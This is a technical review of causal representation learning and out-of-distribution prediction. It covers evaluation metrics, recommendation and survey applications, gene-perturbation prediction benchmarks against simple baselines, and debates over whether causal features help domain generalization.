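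Finding a causal graph is much easier when the variables are measured. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) reports recovering a sparse graph from 40,000 real tunnel readings. The data included the three brightness settings, along with current and light readings. The method was given the environment that had no intervention, but not which colour was changed in each of the other three. This suggests that the main difficulty in the tunnel is recovering the variables from pixels.

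### Representations as measuring instruments

The usual scores can be misleading even when the true variables are known. In the earlier infection example, severity Z₂ is exposure Z₁ plus noise N₂ of the same variance. The rival model that recovers Z₁ and N₂ has an MCC of (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. This is close to the contrastive method's score on the simulated tunnel, even though the rival recovers the noise instead of severity. A model with mixed variables can also get a perfect SHD.

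Yao, Huang and colleagues show in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* that R² has a similar flaw. In this example, a feature that contains only exposure predicts severity with an R² of 0.5, because exposure causes severity. If N₂ had a variance of 0.1, the R² would be 0.91. Therefore, a high R² for severity does not show that a feature measures severity. They also state that the MCC can reach 1 for mixed variables. With linear correlation, it reaches 1 only if every pair is perfectly correlated, but it can come close when the true variables are strongly related.

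They propose judging a learned representation like a measuring instrument, by whether it measures what it should and nothing else. Their score, T-MEX, tests whether each recovered variable is independent of each true one given all the other true variables, and counts the results that differ from what the method guarantees. The rival model would score 1 with unlimited data, because N₂ = Z₂ − Z₁ still depends on exposure once severity is known. With limited data, the tests make mistakes. For five variables, 20 of the 25 tests should find independence, so at a 5% error rate even perfect recovery would produce about one false alarm unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

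How precisely a method must recover the latent variables depends on the question. To adjust for a hidden common cause, an analyst can use any invertible transformation of it, provided the adjustment is flexible enough. If there are several common causes, the analyst doesn't need to separate them as long as the adjustment includes them all. Estimating the size of an effect on a latent outcome also requires recovering the outcome's scale.

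In a simulation, Yao and colleagues used a learned feature to adjust for a hidden common cause. A well-trained feature had an average T-MEX of 0.12. When they mixed two other latent variables into it, its R² for the common cause fell only from 0.998 to 0.94, but its T-MEX rose to 2 and the estimated effect became more biased.

They also applied the score to videos from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes how ants groom each other. Among models that classified grooming with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates of the effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). This is evidence that the score is useful on real data, but computing it requires samples in which the true variables are known. The ant study used labels for grooming.

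### A test with Spotify listeners

Another way to judge a method is whether it improves predictions after deployment. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Spotify's system for generating personalised playlists. Such a system learns from how listeners responded to tracks that an earlier version chose for them, but it has to rank a much wider range of tracks.

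Let T be a track, Z the information about the listener and the session, and Y the listener's response. The method learns a representation g(T) that maximises

I(g(T); Y | Z) − λ · I(g(T); Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about the track that helps predict the response. The second penalises information in the track's representation that reveals which listeners the old system tended to show it to. In practice, a second network tries to match tracks to listeners, and the ranking model learns a representation that makes this difficult.

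The theory assumes that Z contains every relevant common cause, and that once Z and a track's causal properties are known, its other properties do not affect the response. If the second assumption holds, a perfect predictor given T and Z would already make no use of the other properties wherever the records cover them. The penalty can therefore help only because real models are imperfect or because some combinations of track and listener are rare in the records. It can also do harm, because a track's causal properties may be related to its listeners too. Felekis and colleagues recommend the strongest penalty that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy on ordinary validation data.

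The first test of the method used real user and video features from KuaiRand, a public dataset, with simulated clicks and an artificial spurious feature. Accuracy here is the probability that the model ranks a clicked video above an unclicked one. When the spurious correlation disappeared, the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the new model's fell only from 0.722 to 0.721.

The online test compared the existing Spotify ranker with a version of equal capacity trained with the penalty. The two performed similarly on past data. Over two weeks with millions of users, the new version increased track streams by 0.75% (95% confidence interval 0.54% to 0.96%) and minutes played by 0.50% (0.27% to 0.73%), and reduced skips by 0.61% (0.47% to 0.74%). These gains are small, but of the same order of magnitude as those from an earlier complete rebuild of the ranker.

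This is strong evidence that the new training objective helped, a benefit that ordinary offline tests did not reveal. But it gives no evidence that the model found the causes of listeners' behaviour. Felekis and colleagues state that they do not identify the latent causal variables, and they used no interventional training data. They also concede that Z almost certainly omits some common causes. No online test compared this penalty with others, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the causal reasoning behind it.

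A test at NetEase Cloud Music is harder to interpret. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports that listening time rose 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts. But the new model supplied extra candidates alongside the existing system, so some or all of the gain could have come from adding another source of recommendations.

### Values and opinions in social surveys

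Garg and colleagues try to recover latent causes from real data, using survey answers as measurements of people's values and opinions. Each latent variable takes a few ordered levels, and each level raises or lowers the expected answers to particular questions. The model favours explanations in which environments differ in only a few mechanisms. It also rules out changes too small to detect and gives probabilities for different causal structures instead of a single answer.

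In World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2022, with countries as environments, the method found three factors that the researchers interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism. In the model, the first two influence the third. In American data, with regions and degrees of urbanisation as environments, the method found mostly a single dimension that matches the partisan divide.

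These findings are plausible, but the true latent variables are unknown, and the researchers named the factors after seeing which questions they affected. The three factors agree with the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart of cultural differences between countries, but that map summarises correlations in earlier rounds of the same survey. The agreement therefore supports the factors more than the causal arrows between them. The method also assumes that people with the same values give the same distribution of answers in every country. If a question means something different in another language or culture, the model could show this as a difference in values.

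Garg and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by having a large language model generate a version of the American survey with interventions they controlled. The method recovered the structure linking partisanship to opinions on trade, regulation, immigration and poverty. This shows that it can work on survey-like data, although generated answers may follow the intended structure more closely than real people's answers do.

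## Predicting the effects of interventions not seen in training

One reason to learn a causal model is to predict what an intervention will do before anyone tries it. Identifying the model is not always enough, and what else an analyst needs depends on whether the new intervention combines known ones, is a stronger version of a known one, or acts on a variable that no experiment has manipulated.

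Suppose average exposure to the virus is 2, and severity equals exposure plus noise with mean zero. Masks lower everyone's exposure by 1, a drug halves the effect of exposure on severity, and researchers have tested each only on its own. Masks change only the mechanism of exposure and the drug changes only the mechanism of severity, so an analyst with a causal model can combine the two new mechanisms to predict what happens when patients get both. Average exposure is then 1 and average severity is 0.5. Adding the two separate effects would instead predict an average severity of 0, because each intervention alone reduces it from 2 to 1.

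The same model is much less useful for predicting the effect of ten times the dose, because the trial measured only the effect of the tested dose.

If the causal graph over the measured variables is known and there are no hidden common causes, observational data are enough to predict the effect of setting a variable to a value within its usual range, even if nobody has intervened on that variable before. This assumes that the intervention sets that variable and directly changes nothing else. A biologist who suppresses a gene not targeted before may not know how strongly the procedure works or what else it affects. If the variables are latent, data without an intervention on each of them may not identify the model.

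### New combinations of known interventions

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, prove that the reasoning about masks and the drug extends to latent variables. The mixing function must be a polynomial of a certain kind, and the data must include at least one soft intervention on each latent variable. The analyst doesn't need to know the targets or the number of latent variables. With unlimited data:

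1. Observational data identify the number of latent variables, and the variables themselves up to a linear transformation.
2. The interventions reveal which of them share a target, and which targets are ancestors of which others.
3. Under a further condition, the data identify every arrow in the graph.

The second step needs a stronger form of faithfulness, in which adding multiples of other variables to an affected variable never cancels an intervention's effect. The infection example violates this condition because severity minus exposure is pure noise, which masks don't change. Zhang and colleagues give an example that satisfies it, in which a variable depends on the square of its cause and the intervention changes the cause's variance.

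Even knowing the whole graph doesn't identify the individual latent variables. A soft intervention can leave any dependence on exposure in place, so the second variable could equally well be severity or "severity plus exposure". The effects of combining interventions are still predictable. With the drug, the average of severity plus exposure is 1.5 times exposure. If masks reduce average exposure to 1, the average sum is 1.5, and subtracting exposure gives an average severity of 0.5, as before. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general for interventions with different targets. If two interventions act on the same variable, prediction requires an extra assumption, for example that both shift the variable's average and that the shifts add up.

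Correctly predicting the effect of a combination of interventions is weak evidence that a causal model is right. If the system is linear and each intervention only shifts an average, a model with the causal arrow reversed can fit all the single-intervention data. It also predicts the combined effect correctly, because the effects add up.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on human cells in which biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to raise the activity of one or two out of 105 genes. They trained a neural network on 8,907 unmodified cells and on the cells with one activated gene, then predicted the activity of 5,000 genes in cells with two activated genes, for 112 different pairs. The R² between the predicted and observed averages was 0.98 over all 5,000 genes and 0.88 over the 20 that responded most.

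The first figure is weak evidence of accurate prediction, because genes differ greatly in their normal activity and most barely respond, so a prediction of no change would probably also have a high R². Removing the causal layer is a better test of its contribution. Without it, the network had the same R² on pairs and a slightly smaller distance between predicted and observed distributions (0.427 compared with 0.432, within the margin of error). This is unsurprising, since the causal layer was linear and treated each activation as a shift, which a flexible network after it can learn on its own.

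In a simulation with five latent variables, the causal structure did affect how well the model predicted pairs of interventions. The distance between the predicted and true distributions was 0.041 when the model had the right intervention targets and 0.12 to 0.18 when it had wrong ones, even though it fitted single interventions about equally well in both cases.

### Stronger versions of a known intervention

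Suppose every trial so far used a dose between 0 and 1, and the response equalled the dose. At doses above 1, the response might keep rising, level off or fall. All three possibilities fit the data, and knowing that the dose causes the response doesn't help to choose between them.

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove that if the causal function can be any continuous function and the interventions push its inputs outside the training range, no predictor is guaranteed a worst-case error close to the best possible. For any predictor and any number c, there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly but in which the predictor's worst-case error exceeds the best possible one by at least c. This is true even if the data identify the causal function perfectly within the training range. The minimax theorem for causal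 predictors doesn't contradict this, because it describes the true causal function, which is unknown outside the training range.

Extrapolation is possible if the function's values in the training range determine its values everywhere else. This holds for straight lines and for polynomials of a fixed degree, given enough variety in the inputs. Christiansen and colleagues also consider smooth curves that continue as straight lines beyond the data, and provide a method for fitting them.

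A weaker assumption is that the slope never exceeds some bound K. Let δ be the greatest distance from a test input to the nearest point in the training range. The prediction and the truth can each move at most Kδ away from their shared value at the edge of the range, so they differ by at most 2Kδ. If the interventions also remove the influence of hidden common causes on the inputs, the worst-case squared error exceeds the best possible by at most

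4K²δ²

For K = 1, the bound is 1 at a distance of 0.5 and 4 at a distance of 1.

The same problem can arise when the analyst controls a variable A, such as a dose, that affects the outcome only through a measured variable X, such as the drug's concentration in the blood. Even if the outcome depends linearly on X, an unseen dose can change X by an unknown amount. If a hidden variable also influences both X and the outcome, any predictor other than the true causal function can then have arbitrarily large error. Christiansen and colleagues note that a similar result holds when A is a category absent from training, such as a new hospital.

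### Extrapolating with a linear action

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, show how to predict the effect of unseen values of A even when the outcome responds nonlinearly. Their model is

Z = MA + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U

where A is the action, Z the latent variables, X the observed data and Y the outcome. The matrix M and the functions g and ℓ are unknown. A must be independent of the noise terms V and U, but V and U can depend on each other, which allows for hidden common causes of Z and Y.

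The result assumes that the action has a linear effect on Z and that V can take any value. Suppose Z = A + V, where V is N(0, 1), Y = ℓ(Z) = Z², and the training data cover actions between −1 and 1. The average outcome for action a is a² + 1, so it lies between 1 and 2 throughout training. A regression of Y on A gives no guide to the average at a = 3, which is 10. But some training cases have Z near 3 because V was large, so we can use them to estimate ℓ at values of Z that the actions alone would not reach. Because the action's effect is linear, we can also work out how far the new action shifts the distribution of Z. The prediction is then the average of ℓ(3 + V) over V.

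If U and V are dependent, cases with a large V are unusual in other ways too, and their outcomes partly reflect the hidden cause. The method corrects for this by estimating V as the difference between Z and the value predicted from the action, then including this estimate in the regression for Y. Economists call this the control function approach.

When Z is latent, a neural network must first infer it from X. Saengkyongam and colleagues train the network to keep all the information in X while making the average of its features a linear function of A. Under smoothness and variety conditions, this recovers Z up to an invertible linear transformation and a constant, which is enough because the action still shifts the transformed variables linearly. The analyst doesn't have to separate the latent variables from each other or find the graph between them, so the method requires much less than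 theorems on causal representation learning are meant to establish. It can extrapolate mostly because the action's effect is assumed to be linear.

The guarantee also relies on rare cases in the training data. In the example, predicting the outcome at a = 3 requires knowing ℓ at values up to about 5, but with a training action of 1, only about 3 cases in 100,000 have a Z above 5. In simulations with 10,000 samples, the method extrapolated better when the training actions covered a wider range. When it was trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1, with up to ten latent variables, it had a much lower error than a neural network that predicted Y from A and did about as well as a version given the true Z. All the simulations satisfied the linearity assumption, which many real actions violate. For example, the effect of a drug often levels off at high doses.

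### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Single-cell experiments are a demanding real-world test, because biologists can perturb thousands of genes one at a time but could never try every pair. Several teams have built neural networks to predict the effects of untested perturbations. Some are foundation models, which learn from the gene activity of millions of cells before being fine-tuned on perturbation data. GEARS instead uses existing knowledge of how genes are related. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compares it with another neural network, a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads effects linearly through an inferred gene network.

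Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested GEARS, five foundation models and another deep model, CPA. For combinations, they used data from the same original experiment as Zhang and colleagues, with perturbations of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. They repeated this with five random splits and measured error over the 1,000 most active genes.

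The additive baseline predicts the effect of activating two genes together by adding the changes from activating each gene alone. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep model had a substantially higher error. The results were similar with other error measures and other sets of genes.

Additive predictions are hard to beat on average because genes seldom interact strongly enough to detect. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model that captures the mechanisms should predict these interactions better than an additive model, as the causal model did with masks and the drug. But none of the deep models identified interactions better than a baseline that predicts no change. This baseline can identify some interactions because the true effect of a pair is sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate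 effects. The deep models rarely predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

To test genes that no training experiment had perturbed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three datasets and two simple baselines. One gives the same answer for every new gene, the average over all the training perturbations. The other is a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

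where Y contains the activity of each measured gene under each perturbation. G and P describe each measured gene and each perturbed gene by a few numbers, W is a fitted matrix and b is the average activity of each measured gene. For a new perturbation, the model takes the gene's numbers from how its activity varied when biologists perturbed other genes. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

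The same linear model consistently beat every other approach when P was learned from another perturbation dataset, which came from a different type of cell in two of the three tests. Pretraining on ordinary cells gave only a small benefit. So the most useful information about an intervention untried in one environment was the effect of that intervention, or of similar ones, in another. The predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two types of cell.

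These results don't directly test causal representation learning, because none of the seven models tries to recover latent causes and the graph between them. But causal models should also be tested against simple addition. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with others, so its high R² doesn't show that it would beat this baseline.

### Disputes about metrics and data

The benchmark had only four datasets and did not exclude perturbations that might have failed to change the target gene, although the developers of the models were asked to check their code. Other teams have reached similar conclusions. For example, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that outperformed the leading deep models.

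*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that casts doubt on the usual metrics. Many perturbations have similar side effects, such as stress or a halt in cell division. In one dataset, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unperturbed cells. If the score is the correlation between predicted and observed changes from unperturbed cells, a model can do well by learning this shared response without learning anything about the particular gene. Across ten datasets, using the average of all perturbed cells as the prediction scored higher on this measure than GEARS, CPA and the foundation model scGPT for single-gene perturbations not seen in training.

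Their framework therefore focuses on what distinguishes one perturbation from another. By this standard, predicting the effects of perturbing unseen genes is even harder than the usual scores suggest, though some methods partly recover the effects for groups of genes with related functions. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest the Arc Institute launched in 2025, includes a similar test of whether a prediction is closer to the true effect of perturbing its own gene than to the effects of perturbing other genes.

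Better metrics could change the ranking, because a baseline that predicts the same response for every perturbed gene can't score well on differences between genes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks with metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But metrics that reward predicting shared responses can't explain why the deep models failed to find interactions, since an interaction is specific to one pair of genes.

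Simple methods are also competitive when the intervention is known but the group of cells is new. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this for four datasets, where methods are trained on how some groups of cells respond to a stimulus and then predict the response of another group.

### Recognising actions on new objects

Research on images often addresses the related but easier problem of identifying an intervention from its effects. In the Causal Triplet benchmark, a model receives pictures from before and after an action and has to name the action. Some tests pair familiar actions and objects in new ways, such as opening a drawer after training only on opening doors and closing drawers. Others use types of object absent from training.

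Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent an action by the difference between the features of the two pictures:

δ = φ(after) − φ(before)

where φ is a neural network. Anything that stays the same, such as the background, should cancel out. The classifier sees only δ, and training encourages δ to be similar whenever the action is the same and to have few nonzero entries. This last goal comes from the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The table gives accuracy for the best version of each method.

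| Test | Best earlier method | Delta embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes with one object, new pairings | 47% | 95% |
| Synthetic scenes with one object, new objects | 54% | 75% |
| Synthetic scenes with several objects, new objects | 42% | 48% |
| Real kitchens, new objects | 27% | 34% |

Taking the difference δ seems to matter more than the extra training goals. With new objects in single-object scenes, an earlier method with the same type of pretrained network scored 47%. Classifying δ without the extra goals raised this to 67%, and adding them raised it to 75%. Removing only the sparsity goal lowered the score by two points. The choice of pretrained network also mattered. In scenes with several objects, one version scored only 30%, the same as a standard image network.

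Alimisis and Diou acknowledge that accuracy on real scenes is too low for practical use. They also point out that a single δ per action can't represent actions that look different on different objects.

### Enforcing the independences that an intervention implies

If A causes B, a perfect intervention on B makes the two independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, use this fact to train a network that predicts both variables. A network trained in the ordinary way often relies on B to predict A, because the two are correlated in observational data and B may be easier to detect. The paper proves that, in a linear model, the best predictor on the training data still gives some weight to B as long as any of the data are observational. Adding interventional samples therefore reduces this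 reliance but does not eliminate it.

The RepLIn method learns separate features for A and B and penalises any statistical dependence between them, but only on the interventional samples. A second loss term keeps each set of features informative about its own variable.

In a synthetic test with two binary variables, A and B, RepLIn predicted A after interventions on B with 88% accuracy when half the training data were interventional. The best of eight other methods, including IRMv1, reached 80%. When only 1% of the data were interventional, the figures were 78% and 74%. On photographs of faces and on online comments, RepLIn also lost less accuracy than ordinary training did, though the researchers created the causal relations in both datasets by choosing which examples to include.

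RepLIn's advantage depends on having enough interventional data. In a system of five variables, when half the data were interventional, RepLIn predicted the variable A after interventions on one of its effects with 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for ordinary training. When only 10% were interventional, it did slightly worse than ordinary training (72% compared with 74%). The method also requires knowing which variable each intervention targeted and what that variable's parents are. The test interventions were of the same kind as those in training, so these gains show that a model can learn more from the interventions it has seen, but not how well it would predict the effects of new ones.

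## Do causal predictors do better on new populations?

Most users of a predictive model never intervene on anything. They train it on people in some hospitals, states or schools and apply it to people elsewhere. In theory, they should predict from only the causes of the target if the target's own mechanism is stable and other shifts may be large. On real data, this advice has mostly failed to improve accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether the advice or the tests are at fault.

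### DomainBed and later image benchmarks

The first large negative result came from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine training algorithms and three rules for choosing an algorithm's settings. They regard an algorithm without such a rule as incomplete. When they implemented ERM carefully, it performed as well as the best earlier methods.

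The differences between ERM and its best competitor were small, and ERM was ahead in some comparisons and behind in others. The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports an average accuracy of 77.5% for ERM on VLCS, compared with 75.9% for the best competitor. On the paintings in PACS, ERM scored 84.7% and the best competitor 87.9%.

Benchmarks have changed since then. WILDS added ten datasets with natural shifts, including satellite images and tissue slides. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), even methods that do well on synthetic tests still had large performance gaps on WILDS. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring in new kinds of input from shifts that change how features relate to the label. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) criticises starting from networks pretrained on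 labelled images and recommends testing on several unseen environments instead of one.

The main result still holds after these changes. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that no method consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or WILDS.

### Sixteen tasks with features sorted by hand

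A method that fails on DomainBed may have found the wrong features in the pixels. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by using tables with named features and choosing the causal ones themselves, with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. Their 16 classification tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They call a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A broader set, which they call arguably causal, adds features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.

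One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with environments defined by race. It has 25 features.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal, including the four above | 17 | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health |
| Anti-causal | 6 | Hypertension, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

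Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin therapy can cause weight gain. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They gave each method 50 tuning trials and selected models using only data from the training environments. They then measured accuracy on new cases from the training environments (in-domain) and on cases from an unseen environment (out-of-domain). They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison.

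In all 16 tasks, the full set of features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal set also did at least as well as the causal set in every task, again up to the margin of error. For diabetes, accuracy was about 87–88% in domain and 83% out of domain, and the choice of features changed it by only about a percentage point.

A predictor could be less accurate everywhere and still lose less accuracy in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt found no such advantage for causal features. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal features. It dropped less with causal features only in predicting hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the majority label.

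Models with only causal features came close to always predicting the majority label in seven of the 16 tasks, so much of their disadvantage probably comes from how little information this conservative set of features contains about the target. By design, the set may also leave out true parents of the target, which would violate the first premise of the minimax theorem. The arguably causal set is a fairer test of the theory, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set in 15 tasks.

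Five tasks had anti-causal features. On their own, these features did no better in domain than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five. This can happen because a feature changes accuracy only if it moves a predicted probability past 50%. If hypertension raised someone's probability of diabetes from 10% to 25%, the best guess would still be "no diabetes". For someone already at 40% because of other features, the same evidence could change the guess by pushing the probability past 50%.

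Causal algorithms didn't help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, risk extrapolation and three similar methods, and none outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any parents in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report results for it. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from conditional independences, did so in four of 14 tasks. It identified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly an effect.

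Nastl and Hardt concede that they probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models, leaving out or adding single features and trying 500 random subsets per task. No subset significantly beat the full set except in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set there left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result, but it may be that different groups of pupils find different skills hard.

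### How much the non-causal features add

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the same grouping of features on datasets from TableShift, the benchmark that supplied most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst training group.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
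| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except IRM, most of the improvement comes from adding features that may well be causes. Adding the remaining features improves XGBoost by 0.3 points and slightly reduces accuracy for three other methods. These averages come from random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned their models, so the small reductions don't contradict their result. But the averages suggest that discarding doubtful causes hurts accuracy much more than discarding features that are clearly not causes.

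### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the minimax theorem, but they conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They point out that this would not surprise social scientists. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, find signs of such instability in Nastl and Hardt's appendix. They looked at three tasks where the full feature set had the largest advantage: predicting income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had labelled many of the features with the largest concept shift (a change in their relation to the target) as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many non-causal features showed little or no shift,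 so a model that used them had reliable information that the causal model lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues attribute the unstable causes to wrong labels or unmeasured confounders, but measuring shifts one feature at a time could also make a cause look unstable when the mechanism hasn't changed. The theory predicts a stable relation between the target and all its parents together, not between the target and each parent separately. If insurance depends on age and income, and older people are poorer in one state than in another, the relation between age and insurance will differ between the states even if the mechanism is the same.

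They also ran a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r a set of non-causal features and s the strength of their relation to y. With s = 1 in training, the model with all features did better when s stayed at 1 in testing, while the causal model did better when s became −1.

The causal model starts to outperform the model with all features well before the relation reverses. Suppose x and r are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and b·r has variance B. With unlimited training data, the expected squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²B for the model with all features and 1 + s²B for the causal model. These errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model does better once the relation falls below half its training strength.

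This simulation shows the value of stable features rather than causal ones. Its equation even makes r look like a cause of y, and x does better only because its coefficient never changes. If a were unstable and b stable, the "non-causal" features would do better. Machlanski and colleagues fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking that each feature was stable before including it, but such a check would select features by their behaviour across environments instead of by expert causal knowledge. Their evidence therefore explains why the causal features did badly, but it doesn't show that an analyst should have preferred them. They conclude that causality has more to offer than rules for selecting features.

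### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ERM and of large feature sets to hidden confounders, which are common causes of the features and the target. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies could affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the confounder's distribution differs between environments, a non-causal feature can improve predictions by acting as a proxy for the confounder.

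The earlier example, in which an unmeasured gene H regulates both X and the target Y, shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose H also regulates a third gene, and we measure its activity as W = H + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. W is not a cause of Y. If the mean of H shifts by t, the expected squared errors are:

| Predictor | Error | Error at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True causal coefficient of X | 5 + 4t² | 21 |
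| Regression on X | 3.67 + 1.78t² | 10.8 |
| Regression on X and W | 1.73 + 0.13t² | 2.3 |

This benefit requires a stable relation between W and H. If a new batch of equipment adds m to every reading of W without changing H, the third predictor's error is 1.73 + 2.12m². This exceeds the causal coefficient's error of 5 when m is above about 1.24.

Reddy and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that good predictions under such shifts require learning relationships specific to each environment. They start from an exact formula for how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about Y. Let Φ be the features a model has learned, E the environment and I mutual information. Then I(Y; Ŷ) equals

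I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[ I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) ]

They argue that the terms in square brackets cancel if a hidden variable influences both X and Y, and one of them also causes the other. In that case, a model should maximise the information its features provide within each environment, minus any information not used in the prediction.

This cancellation does not hold in general. Suppose a hidden variable U is almost always 0 in one hospital and almost always 1 in another of equal size. X almost always equals U, and Y is 1 exactly when X and U are both 1. In the pooled data, X predicts Y almost perfectly, so it provides about one bit of information about Y. Within each hospital, X and Y hardly vary, so the shortened formula gives almost zero.

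The evidence that such confounding is common is also weak. Reddy and colleagues infer it from finding every type of shift in eight real datasets, but a state changing its eligibility rules could produce the same pattern without any hidden confounder. Some of their estimates must be wrong. The shift in the features plus the concept shift must equal the shift in the target plus the shift in the features given the target, by the rules of probability. For food stamps, the 2025 version of the paper gives about 2.23 for the first sum and 0.16 for the second.

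Shifting confounders are still a plausible reason for the advantage of extra features. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, adding proxies reduced the error when a confounder shifted. It is unknown how much of the advantage on real data comes from such shifts.

### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Another reply is that most benchmarks don't test what causal methods are designed to do. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, call a benchmark misspecified if relying on spurious features does not hurt performance under its shift. ERM can then use every correlation in the training data and still do well. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper from the same group, states that a test is useful only if the new environment reverses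 the spurious correlation or sufficiently reduces its signal relative to the noise.

Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using two scores, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. The label is 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The shape score equals the label plus normal noise of variance 1. The background score equals k times the label plus independent noise with the same distribution, and k = 1 in training. The classifier adds the shape score to w times the background score and guesses "cow" if the sum is positive. ERM would choose w = 1.

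| Weight w on background | Accuracy in training | Test, k = 0.7 | Test, k = 0.2 | Test, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 80% | 50% |

Using the background with w = 1 does harm once k falls below about 0.41, so a benchmark with k = 0.7 would make ERM look robust. If k stays at 1, using the background does harm once the variance of the background noise more than triples.

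The last column also shows why Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues treat "accuracy on the line" as a warning sign. In many benchmarks, models with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy, and they lie close to a rising line after a standard transformation of both accuracies. Researchers have often taken this as evidence that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. In the example, when the correlation reverses, the models that score best in training score worst in testing.

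Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions for a harmful shift hold. They audited leading datasets and found that most still display it, which suggests that these datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They list a few well-specified datasets and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more.

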